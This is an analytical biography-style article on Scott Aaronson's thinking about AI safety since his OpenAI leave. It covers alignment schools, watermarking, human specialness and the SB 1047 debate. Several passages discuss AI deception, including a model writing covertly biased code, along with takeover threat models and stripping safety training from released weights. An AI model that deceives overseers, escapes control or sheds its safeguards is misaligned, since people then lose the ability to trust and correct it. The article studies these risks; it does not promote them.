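# Scott Aaronson on AI capabilities and AI safety since leaving OpenAI

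## Aaronson's two years at OpenAI and his return to Texas in 2024

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, where he holds a chair and directs the Quantum Information Center. He works on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and especially on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. He has written a blog, Shtetl-Optimized, since 2005. From 2022 to 2024 he took leave from Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. He focused most on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting an AI to do what people want. Since leaving OpenAI, he has continued to write about AI's abilities and dangers, and he has publicly revised some of his views.

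The job grew out of a comment thread on Aaronson's blog, where several readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as hypothetical and answered that he would need a technical problem, even a small one, that he might be able to solve. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the answer and wrote to ask whether he was serious. In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would take a one-year leave, spend it mostly at home in Texas, and reserve 30% of his time for his quantum centre and his students. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement and told readers to expect no proprietary information. He also said he could not disprove the suspicion that OpenAI wanted his name more than his results. His bosses were Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, who led what the company later called the Superalignment team. The team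 worked on keeping very capable AI under human direction. Aaronson's leave was extended to a second year, and his home page lists both 2022–2023 and 2023–2024 as years of leave.

At first Aaronson did not know what he would work on. The possible topic closest to his own field was how a weaker agent can verify the behaviour of a stronger one. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly (the P ≠ NP conjecture). If they are right, checking a solution can sometimes take vastly less computing power than finding one, which would help humans supervise a machine cleverer than they are. Aaronson noted that the gap is much smaller in machine learning. Recognising a picture of a cat is easier than producing one, but not exponentially easier, and engineers can use the generator to improve the recogniser. He wondered whether debates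 between competing AIs could widen the gap. Paul Christiano, a former undergraduate of his at MIT who had helped start OpenAI's safety group, had already brought such ideas into the field.

### The "Reform" position of 2022 and 2023

Aaronson had known since about 2005 of the people who warned that AI might destroy humanity, but he kept his distance for most of that time. He explained in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because researchers need something external to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had its theory decades before it had interesting machines, while deep learning had abundant data and almost no theory. In his view, alignment had neither until the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 gave people real systems to test ideas on.

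In *Reform AI Alignment*, from November 2022, Aaronson named two schools of thought about AI risk after branches of Judaism. He used "Orthodox", or elsewhere "Yudkowskyan", for the school of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone unless humanity stops its development. He placed himself in the "Reform" school. Aaronson described the Orthodox as worrying about an AI with goals of its own that looks harmless, crosses a threshold within hours or days, and then sets about killing everyone. He thought this was possible but worried at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon, which he expected to become an existential threat much earlier. He also feared a slow disaster like climate change, which well-informed people see coming decades ahead and still fail to prevent. He doubted that intelligence alone would be enough for a takeover, because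 he thought a hostile AI would also need a stable power source, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies.

These different fears led to different advice. Aaronson wanted research on existing models because he saw it as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work, and he thought winning over the public was close to a moral duty. The Yudkowskyans, he wrote, saw little use in public outreach and expected a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate. Some of them discussed a "pivotal act", a drastic step such as using a friendly AI to impose worldwide surveillance so that nobody could build a hostile one. Aaronson thought such an act might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

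Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who then worked at OpenAI, replied to the post point by point in its comments. He thought that half of Aaronson's eight contrasts misdescribed the Yudkowskyan side. Even Yudkowsky, he wrote, had often spoken of a transition lasting about six months, and nobody denied that an AI would need electricity. He said the dispute was over how hard it would be for an AI to win human allies by playing dumb and seeming nice. He accepted the other four contrasts as lopsided but basically right, and took the Yudkowskyan side of them. He guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI for perhaps a year before AI could plan to do so on its own. He put the chance that they would do it in that year at about 5%, far below the risk from misaligned AI. He also asked what anyone could learn from an image generator's failures about controlling a system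 that might deceive its examiners.

Aaronson's best answer to that last question, given in his interview with Filan, is that deception will develop gradually, like every other ability. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, in a way no inspector would notice, and the model produced code with a condition named "not five". Aaronson judged that AI had reached a preschooler's level of deceit, and he expected researchers to be able to watch and learn as it improved. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity sounded doomed if the jump came all at once. He called the gradual picture more plausible and more productive to work on, but only its plausibility is a reason to believe it. His evidence was that successive GPT models had improved steadily at mathematics, which is some evidence about how skills grow but weaker evidence about whether a skilled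 deceiver would hide its progress. He said he would be more scared if an AI deceived humans for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet or covered its tracks.

### Two figures of 2%

Early in 2023 Aaronson gave the same number for two different quantities, and some readers confused them. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. This was the risk he would accept for that knowledge, not an estimate of the actual risk. One commenter immediately called his position inconsistent, arguing that no reasonable person could put the actual risk below about 0.3.

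Aaronson gave the estimate in March, after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the danger was only 2%. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said so and that the answer depended on the question. He put the probability of any kind of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow, since it would be involved in everything. He put the probability that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. He gave a similar, maybe higher, probability to the race playing a central role in saving humanity, and he concluded that research should proceed with extreme caution. The case for going ahead therefore rested on two roughly equal guesses, and a modest change in either would upset that balance. Aaronson conceded that any defence of such figures might end in made-up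 numbers.

Aaronson described his reasoning as partly emotional, because fearing a being for its intelligence reminded him of bullies who persecute clever children. The rest concerned the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. He accepted that such a mind could exist but denied that it would come about easily. He argued that education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their power to achieve them, and that a machine that had mastered moral philosophy might question its own instructions. As evidence, he cited the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists. He anticipated the objection that human history is no guide to a machine with a fixed objective, and answered that ChatGPT does not seem to pursue one either. That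 is a fair observation about ChatGPT, but his opponents were arguing about its successors. In April 2023, he wrote in *Quips are what I've got* that he had no set of beliefs with which to decide whether AI progress should pause.

### Watermarking

Aaronson's most concrete work at OpenAI was a watermark for text. A language model chooses each next word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Aaronson's scheme, from autumn 2022, replaces some of that randomness with numbers generated from a secret key, which look random to anyone without it. Certain word combinations then appear more often, and whoever holds the key can detect them from the text alone, with no loss of quality that a reader would notice. In May 2024 he still hoped to help get the scheme deployed. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (August 2026)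 that they mostly feared losing customers. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that nearly 30% of users in a company survey would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave other reasons, including that translation removes the mark and that it might stigmatise non-native speakers who write with AI. Google put a similar scheme into its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced one in 2026, apparently to comply with EU rules. That October, an update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) extended the company's work on marking AI output to text in the EU.

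### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Sutskever, who had sat on that board, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike also resigned, and OpenAI split the Superalignment team among other groups. Aaronson (2024) wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* on 20 May that both departures saddened him and that Leike's shocked him.

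Aaronson then said that in two years of visiting the office and meeting leaders and engineers, he had never found a room where people laughed at those who took talk of safety seriously. He said the staff he met were "dead serious" about getting AI right. He added that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety, and he had also planned from the outset to work largely from Texas, so he saw only part of the company. But he had little to gain by flattering OpenAI, which, he reported in *In Support of SB 1047*, had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The stronger evidence against his favorable account came from Leike, who complained in his parting statement that safety had taken a back seat to products.

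Many critics would accept everything Aaronson said about OpenAI's staff and still object to the company. When he visited the Bay Area in early 2023, friends in the rationalist community, the base of support for Yudkowsky's ideas, asked him how he could defend OpenAI's existence at all, when its alliance with Microsoft had drawn Google into a race. He asked whether they would rather he not work on safety there. They told him to carry on, but this did not answer their question about the company. In his May 2024 post, he wrote that outsiders could fairly ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives, how much computing power a company should set aside for alignment, what governments should force it to do, and what employees should be free to disclose. He said he did not know the answers.

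In the same post, he admitted that he had spent 15 years mostly avoiding the subject of AI risk, and that this now seemed "a huge mistake". In June 2022 he had defended the delay as principled, arguing that almost no research programme succeeds for decades against mainstream opposition, though he allowed that he might be flattering himself. In February 2023 he had apologised for being too dismissive, but maintained that most of his literal words held up. The 2024 admission was about his own neglect of the problem, and he did not make one about Yudkowsky until 2026.

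His tone about the company hardened that autumn, when OpenAI planned to free its business from the control of its founding nonprofit. In his post *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson wrote that the company was "abandoning any pretense" of nonprofit control. He said that to many people the old board now looked entirely vindicated in fearing that Altman would leave the founding mission behind, and added drily that he had liked that mission and the beliefs of the previous Altman. Eighteen months earlier, he had fully endorsed Altman's statement on how OpenAI would prepare for human-level AI. The post also mourned the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill he had supported. Its first commenter, Jon Awbrey, argued that talk of aligning AI with human interests missed the larger problem of aligning corporations with them. OpenAI's plan bore on the question about incentives that Aaronson had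 left open in May, because the company's engineers, however earnest, do not decide who controls it. The nonprofit ultimately kept formal control when OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and it holds about a quarter of the new corporation's shares.

### Alignment theory at UT Austin

In May 2024, Aaronson said he would turn at least some of his academic work toward problems where theoretical computer science meets AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for grants. That autumn he was still asking wealthy readers to fund a postdoc. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation it advises, lists the grant at $1,650,000 over three years. By the time Aaronson announced the grant in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, two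 PhD students and several undergraduates had started work. The topics continued his interests at OpenAI: what goes on inside neural networks, how someone might hide a cryptographic backdoor in one, and how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem.

Aaronson has also continued to give talks. In 2025 he spoke remotely at a workshop on watermarking at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and that October he addressed an alignment workshop run by the British government's AI safety institute. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of the second talk, he described himself as "moonlighting" in the field. That seems about right, given his publications, stated interests and teaching. He never published a paper on his watermarking scheme, because by the time he came to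 write one, other researchers had already absorbed the idea and moved past it. His home page still lists quantum computing and complexity theory as his research interests, and after his return he taught three courses on quantum subjects before the first on alignment, "AI Alignment Theory", in autumn 2026.

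## The 2024 lectures on what remains special about humans

In early 2024, during his second year at OpenAI, Aaronson lectured at MindFest, a conference in Florida. He posted the text on 12 February as *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, and also gave an 18-minute version at TEDxPaloAlto. He asked what people would still be for if AI goes right and keeps improving until it can do nearly any mental task at least as well as they can. Much of the debate about AI safety instead concerns how to stop AI from going disastrously wrong.

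Aaronson described three broad futures. In the first, AI progress fizzles out, as it had before, and produces nothing beyond better versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Even that might change the economy as much as the internet did. In the second, AI kills everyone. Some of his friends put the chance of this above 90%, and few put it below 10%. In the third, AI surpasses the ablest humans without turning against them, either because systems trained as they are today don't tend to do so or because people learn to prevent it. He guessed that life would then change about as much in this century as it had in the previous 20,000 years. His question about human purpose matters most in this third future.

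### Justaism

Aaronson complained that people constantly confuse two questions. One is what AI will do, including whether it will outperform people at everything or take over from them. The other is whether it will ever truly think or only appear to. A person could answer yes to either and no to the other. He used the name "justaism" for dismissing the first question with an answer to the second, as in the argument that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, so an AI takeover is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation.

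The joke works against anyone who thinks a simple mechanism must have small effects. Seth Finkelstein, a commenter, thought that view was too easy a target. He suggested a stronger version of the sceptics' claim, that GPT has no internal view of the world, and pointed out that a system could transform the economy without being the kind that wipes out humanity. Aaronson answered that the weak version dominated much of linguistics, cognitive science and AI ethics, and that he had to deal with it before anyone could discuss what a language model knows or wants.

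He gave a fuller argument in an interview at a British ideas festival in May 2024. Adam Treat, who works in AI, summarised it in the comments on Aaronson's post *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, and Aaronson called the summary superb. According to the summary, descriptions such as "it just predicts the next word" don't show that AI can't think, because a brain also reduces to simple parts. Anyone who says that brains think and AI does not must name some other difference. Treat noted that Aaronson had suggested one himself, that a brain may be impossible to copy. In November 2025, Aaronson debated the subject again in *Is AI Just a Tool?*, an episode of the podcast *Increments*. The co-host Vaden Masrani argued that AI is just a tool, and they discussed whether any principle prevents it from becoming as general as people.

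### The Aaronson Thesis and a $100 bet

Aaronson also says that whenever AI meets the sceptics' standard, they set a new one. By his account, they considered chess the height of human strategy until a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then said the same of Go until a computer beat Lee Sedol. After that, they said they would take notice when AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a friend of Aaronson's, replied that this was rewriting history, because the victory at Go had surprised everyone and nobody was blasé about it afterwards. Aaronson conceded that his story did not fit every sceptic.

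Aaronson proposed the Aaronson Thesis to set a fixed standard for judging AI. He claimed that it is "only a matter of years" before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best human performance in any contest that has suitably objective rules, offers the AI enough examples of play, and was not designed specifically to tell humans from machines. The thesis does not cover human activities that have no objective score. Aaronson called it falsifiable despite its "weasel phrases", but it sets no number of years, so a defender could answer any failure by asking for more time.

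Aaronson bet Davis $100 that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the questions into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days on some problems. *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a discussion of that result, cites Paul Christiano's early 2022 estimate of only an 8% chance of gold by 2025.

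In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, exactly the cutoff for gold. Both systems solved the first five problems and scored nothing on the sixth. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired its own judges, while the Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers and the Olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's score in a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Aaronson won on the terms he gave in the lecture, but neither man appears to have said publicly whether Davis paid. Davis did not mention the bet in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), his assessment of the results with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

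Davis and Marcus called the scores "awfully impressive" but thought Olympiad skills were far from the most important in mathematical research. They dismissed a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy", though AI proved famous conjectures in 2026.

The medals settled the bet more clearly than they supported the thesis, which is about the best human performance. Twenty-six of the 630 contestants scored higher than either system. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. It was also unclear what counted as AI "of the current kind". Davis had asked whether this included DeepMind's earlier geometry program, which combined a language model with a hand-programmed theorem prover. Aaronson said it did, which makes the thesis easier to satisfy. He did not need this wider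 definition in 2025 if OpenAI's system was, as the company said, a general-purpose language model.

The results do count against one form of Justaism. In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson recounts a dream in which a fellow computer scientist compares AI to a program that searches a table of answers written by humans. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a table of old answers would not be enough to solve them.

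### The Beatles and the value of scarcity

There is no agreed way to score much of what people value. Aaronson asked whether an AI could be as good at composing music as the Beatles. He divided their achievement into ideas about where 1960s music should go and skill in carrying out those ideas. He thought that if an AI trained on their songs wrote 5,000 more in the style of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude", most people would say it had matched only their skill. They would want to know whether it would have chosen to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it.

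If an AI did make something that new, listeners might not recognise it as good. Aaronson says that the Beatles changed the standard by which people judge music, that Shakespeare did the same for plays, and that both needed luck and force of will as well as talent. The commenter Bill Benzon supported the point about luck, arguing that Shakespeare owes his near-mythic status partly to German intellectuals, who put him at the centre of their literary canon when the idea of a national literature was taking shape. If greatness depends on persuading a civilisation to adopt a new standard, an AI would have to do that too.

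Aaronson doubted that people would have a reason to follow AI's lead in art. He had made poems and pictures with AI but never wanted to frame one, because he knew he could get a thousand others, equally good on average, by refreshing the page. An AI that can produce any number of alternatives "never really 'commits' to anything", he said. If a person picks one of the thousand, that person has made the artistic decision. A human artist has time for only so many works and changes while making them, so each choice is final. He concluded that human frailty and mortality would remain the main source of human specialness after all the others had gone.

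He admitted that this was unfair to the AI, which might look like a genius if everyone agreed not to look at its other attempts. This is also a problem for the argument. If a company ran a model once, published a single poem and deleted the model, the poem would be as final as any human work, but it is hard to believe that many more people would want it on the wall. People may care more about who made a work than about how scarce it is. Another commenter, Henning Dekant, expected people to value human work because it came from a human mind, much as dogs like people but prefer other dogs. But Dimitris Papadimitriou predicted that most fans of commercial pop would not notice when AI replaced the stars.

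Mateus Araújo objected that Aaronson had answered his own question only for artists. Araújo asked what Aaronson would do once AI could prove any theorem he could, faster and more elegantly, and whether he would give up research and become a writer. Aaronson said he had addressed the question, but he did not explain what purpose scientists would then serve. When another reader asked for career advice, Aaronson gave the same advice he would have given before generative AI, but with more emphasis on work that leaves room for creativity. He said that if AI made that advice obsolete, he would not know what to replace it with.

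### Whether anyone could copy a person

The argument from scarcity assumes that people will stay mortal and unique. Aaronson considered whether future technology could scan a brain and run a thousand copies of the person in simulated worlds. He said this depends on how much detail a copy needs. If neurons and synapses form a "clean digital abstraction layer", so that everything important about a person is in which neurons fire and how they connect, a copy needs only classical information, which anyone can duplicate. If a copy must reproduce the brain down to its molecules, quantum mechanics is an obstacle.

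The obstacle is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson stated it without proof, but the proof is short. A quantum state is a vector of length 1, and the inner product ⟨ψ, φ⟩ measures how far two states overlap: it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Quantum mechanics allows only operations that preserve inner products. Suppose that one such operation, U, could copy both ψ and φ onto a blank state b:

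U(ψ ⊗ b) = ψ ⊗ ψ and U(φ ⊗ b) = φ ⊗ φ

⟨ψ, φ⟩ = ⟨ψ, φ⟩²

The second line compares the states' overlap before and after copying. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so U can copy both states only if they are identical or perfectly distinguishable. Ordinary computer data always meets that condition, but quantum states in general do not. Quantum teleportation could still move a brain's state from Earth to Mars, but it would destroy the original.

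Aaronson thought this might give a scientific meaning to personal identity and even to free will. Unknown quantum states left over from the early universe might reach the brain, affect whether a neuron fires and eventually change a decision. A predictor could not learn those states without disturbing them, so it could not even assign reliable probabilities to a person's choices far in the future. Araújo found this idea of freedom outrageous. He wanted his decisions to come from the brain circuitry that makes him who he is, and he did not mind if a good enough scan made them predictable.

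The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies, but a copy of a person may not need to be perfect. One commenter, John K. Clark, pointed out that a brain's quantum state changes trillions of times a second without making anyone a different person. Another, Krishna, asked what would follow if a copy were as similar to you as you are to yourself an hour ago. Aaronson replied that a living brain changes continuously, whereas uploading involves a break at which someone builds a new object from recorded data. That is a real difference, but the theorem does not show that it matters to identity, or that the brain's quantum details matter to anything a person cares about. Aaronson treated this as an open question, and after several days of objections he joked that his hypothesis was "lying bloodied on the ground" and might need a rematch.

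By August Aaronson was stating the idea more cautiously. In the comments on his festival interview, he wrote that existing public evidence could not rule out the view that people are just computations, with no fundamental difference between meat and silicon. If there is something more to people, he said, the best available clue to what it is is that living things seem hard to copy or rewind.

### Whether being uncopyable matters

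Even if nobody can copy a brain, it does not follow that this is why people matter. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made this objection in the comments on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, later in 2024. She wrote that she judged other people to be conscious from how they behaved, and that people made such judgements long before anyone knew about quantum mechanics. She imagined an evil scientist who secretly replaces the unknown quantum states in a baby's brain with states he has prepared and recorded, so that in principle he could copy her. The girl, Alice, grows up, becomes a computer scientist and has children. Kosoy asked whether Alice's husband should stop regarding her as a person if he found out, and whether Alice would become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

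Aaronson answered with a different story, in which you learn that someone you love came from a warehouse of a thousand identical copies. The owner shoots a few and offers to print replacements. Aaronson thought it obvious that you would feel differently about each copy than you had about the person you believed irreplaceable. He agreed with Kosoy that hidden quantum effects cannot by themselves affect anyone's moral status. But he thought that being able to back up, rewind and replace a being could matter, because it changes how people deal with that being.

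This is a better argument than the one in the lecture, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It explains why losing a unique person is worse in one respect, without showing that each copy has a weaker claim not to be harmed. One reader compared shooting a copy to assaulting someone and then erasing the memory, which would still be wrong. Another pointed out that the copies would start to diverge as soon as they saw the room from different places. The argument also doesn't answer Kosoy's example, because Alice has no copies and her family deals with her exactly as before.

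Being uncopyable might not separate humans from AI either. Commenters on the lecture suggested that an AI might also be uncopyable if it ran on a quantum computer, took random numbers from electronic noise or used cheap chips that tolerate occasional errors from cosmic rays. Aaronson replied that plugging a source of randomness into a digital computer is not enough, because engineers can separate the random input from the computation and copy the rest. Nobody knows how to do that with a brain. He said the answer for the error-prone chips would depend on whether someone could make the same separation. His criterion therefore favours brains over today's computers but would not exclude every possible machine.

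### A religion for AI, and a worthy successor

Aaronson ended the lecture with a proposal for AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had suggested building powerful AI only on noisy analog hardware until researchers solve alignment, so that a hostile system could not easily copy itself. Aaronson thought the profits from digital AI made this unlikely. He proposed instead to give AIs a "religion", meaning a set of ethical axioms. Developers would train the AIs to look for intelligent, creative beings that nobody can copy or back up, and never to destroy them, enslave them or "upgrade" them to digital form against their will. AIs would defer to such beings where possible, because each gets only one chance. Governments would require this until someone solved alignment another way.

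Aaronson was not sure that the proposal would help. A developer who could reliably instil this commandment could presumably instil a simpler one against harming people, so the proposal assumes much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It also adds the risk that an AI would apply the principle to itself. The commenter JaredS imagined an AI that rebuilds itself from light-based components exposed to ancient cosmic radiation, becomes uncopyable within seconds, and could then decide, on Aaronson's own principle, that it matters more than humans do. Krishna added that an AI's treatment of people should not depend on an unsettled question about their brains.

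Aaronson returned to what AIs might value in a 2024 interview for The Trajectory, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. The interview was part of a podcast series on what kind of AI would be a "worthy successor" to humanity. The host, Dan Faggella, held that a far superior AI's values would be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail, and that people should accept this. Aaronson replied that the Golden Rule might be a truth that every thriving civilisation discovers, just as it discovers that 5 is prime. He said that if the morality of humanity's successors turned out to be utterly alien, he would find it hard to have any preferences about their future.

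He later told readers that he was defending only the possibility of objective moral truths, and was not confident that they exist. One reader, David, objected that arithmetic describes how things are, while morality concerns how people ought to behave, and that he knew of no way to test a moral rule. Aaronson answered that 2 + 2 = 4 is not testable either. If two stones placed beside two others always made five, he argued, people should conclude that stones behave strangely, not that arithmetic is wrong. The comparison allows for moral truths that no experiment could confirm, but it gives little reason to think that an AI that discovered them would act on them.

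## Aaronson's case for SB 1047 and his argument about risk in late 2024

Aaronson asked readers to support an AI law far more modest than his idea of having governments impose a religion on AIs. SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024, leaving the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom. In September Aaronson, who had recently returned from OpenAI, urged readers to contact Newsom's office. OpenAI, Meta and nearly all of the venture capital industry opposed the bill. Its supporters included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

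### What the bill required

Aaronson wrote that the bill did remarkably little. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Employees who raised safety concerns would get whistleblower protection. If a company failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused a catastrophe, people could sue it, which he said was presumably true already. He wrote that those were the main provisions, unless he was badly mistaken.

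The summary is accurate but leaves out several of the heavier duties. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy under their control, to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm of similar gravity, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

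Aaronson argued that anyone who thought current AI was harmless should not object to liability, since it would have no serious consequences until harm occurred. This was not quite right, because the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, or seek a fine, over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's threshold. Aaronson's example of liability was faulty AI-written code that causes the kind of small disaster courts deal with regularly, but the bill was about much larger harms, as he told another commenter later in the same thread.

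### Why he supported it

The only explanation Aaronson could find for the tech leaders' opposition was that they might fear that people worried about AI catastrophe, once given a say in regulation, would go on to kill the whole industry. He replied that the same slippery-slope argument would count against any AI regulation. That is true of the argument as he stated it, but a commenter named Ilay made a narrower one. Ilay objected to the precedent of regulating a technology before it had done any significant harm, an objection that would still let lawmakers act afterwards. Aaronson asked whether nuclear power should have gone unregulated until its first disaster. He suggested that rules strict enough to prevent that disaster would have left nuclear power in a much better position today.

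OpenAI said it opposed the bill because AI rules should come from the federal government. Aaronson wrote that everyone agreed with this in principle, but that Congress had essentially no chance of acting soon. A California law would reach almost every important developer anyway, because nearly all of them are based or do business there. He thought people serious about a problem could not reject a real improvement in favour of an ideal one that nobody was offering.

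He also argued that the bill made more sense on his view of the danger than on the Yudkowskyan one. If AI becomes superhuman and hostile almost overnight, a law about safety plans is "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". If the dangers build up gradually, governments have time to respond step by step, as they did with earlier technologies. This argument depends on the gradual view of AI risk that he had defended in 2023, but people who rejected that view could still support the bill. A commenter named Steve, for example, expected superintelligence to kill everyone but backed SB 1047 because it might prevent smaller harms in the meantime.

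### Models that other people modify

The most detailed objection concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone can do this once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model produces. SB 1047 required the original developer to test for dangers from "derivatives" that other people might make. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility for the result. Aaron Roth asked how a developer could evaluate every model that somebody might produce for $9.9 million. Nick Moran added that other modifications had no spending limit, including combining the model with software that might not exist yet. He concluded that the bill effectively outlawed publishing the weights of the largest models.

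Some of the bill's supporters had seen the problem too. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, published in May, Mowshowitz criticised an earlier draft because a "derivative" could include unlimited further training, and he proposed a cap. The final bill included a cap for fine-tuning but not for other modifications. The clause on fine-tuned copies was also muddled. It refers to fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million, but Roth and Moran both took it to mean less than $10 million.

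Aaronson replied that removing the clause would gut the bill, because anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its safety training. He imagined a company whose tests show that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone else undoes that training with a day of computation and publishes the result, and a third party uses it to kill ten million people. Only the third party intended murder, but Aaronson considered the other two guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that stopping the company from publishing those weights would be "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect" of the law.

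Moran accepted that example and offered a harder one. Suppose a developer removes all virology from the training data, so the model has no dangerous knowledge to hide. An adversary who owns unpublished virology research trains a second model on it, fine-tunes the first for $9 million, and spends hundreds of millions running the two together until they design a pathogen. The developer could have prevented this only by keeping the weights private. Moran asked whether the bill would hold the developer responsible, and whether Aaronson thought it should. Another reader, Abhishu Oza, pressed Aaronson for his opinion, but he never gave one.

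The bill's text offered the developer some protection. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, and it excluded harms from combined software if the original model did not "materially contribute" to them. In Moran's story, however, the first model supplies most of the reasoning ability, so a court might well find that it did. A commenter named Sid argued that this kind of uncertainty would stop large companies from releasing weights. That would affect small companies too. Aaronson had said that the $100 million threshold left startups free to innovate, but Malcolm pointed out that many startups build on models that companies such as Meta give away. Aaronson answered neither of them. His pandemic example justifies withholding a model that its developer knows is dangerous, but it doesn't settle how much legal risk to attach to releasing one that seems safe.

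### Copied plans and regulatory capture

A commenter named Neil thought that the bill could make AI safety more fragile. He expected that a company's best defence after a disaster would be that it had done what everyone else was doing, so companies would file nearly identical plans that would all fail in the same way. The bill's text lends this some support, because it required courts to consider whether a developer's plan was inferior, comparable or superior to those of its competitors, although no such comparison would be conclusive.

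Aaronson left Daniel Kokotajlo to answer Neil's objection. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had disputed Aaronson's "Reform" post in 2022 and had since left OpenAI, replied that variety helps only if something favours the better approaches. He thought that competition favoured the worse ones without the law, and that the law would at least give companies a reason to have a plan that looked good to outsiders. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that the bill would make matters worse, but it does not show that the shared plan would be a good one.

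Seth Finkelstein suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back their rivals. Aaronson pointed out that most of the wealthy interests were trying to kill the bill, and that its obligations fell on companies rich enough to spend $100 million on training. Finkelstein said this missed his point, which was that a small company might go bankrupt proving in court that the bill did not apply to it. Aaronson had warned him that he would be unwelcome if he kept repeating himself, and did not reply again. Finkelstein's worry seems reasonable for a company near the threshold, but it is hard to see how anyone could take a company to court over a model that cost $5 million.

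### The veto and Aaronson's middle position

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Two days later, in *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson wrote that Newsom claimed to have rejected the bill only because it did too little about small models, and called this explanation disingenuous. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did warn that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, but he also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Malcolm raised this last point in the comments on Aaronson's post, and Aaronson did not respond to it. On OpenAI's main objection, Newsom largely sided with Aaronson, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Aaronson suspected that the real reasons for the veto were political ambition and lobbying, but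 gave little evidence.

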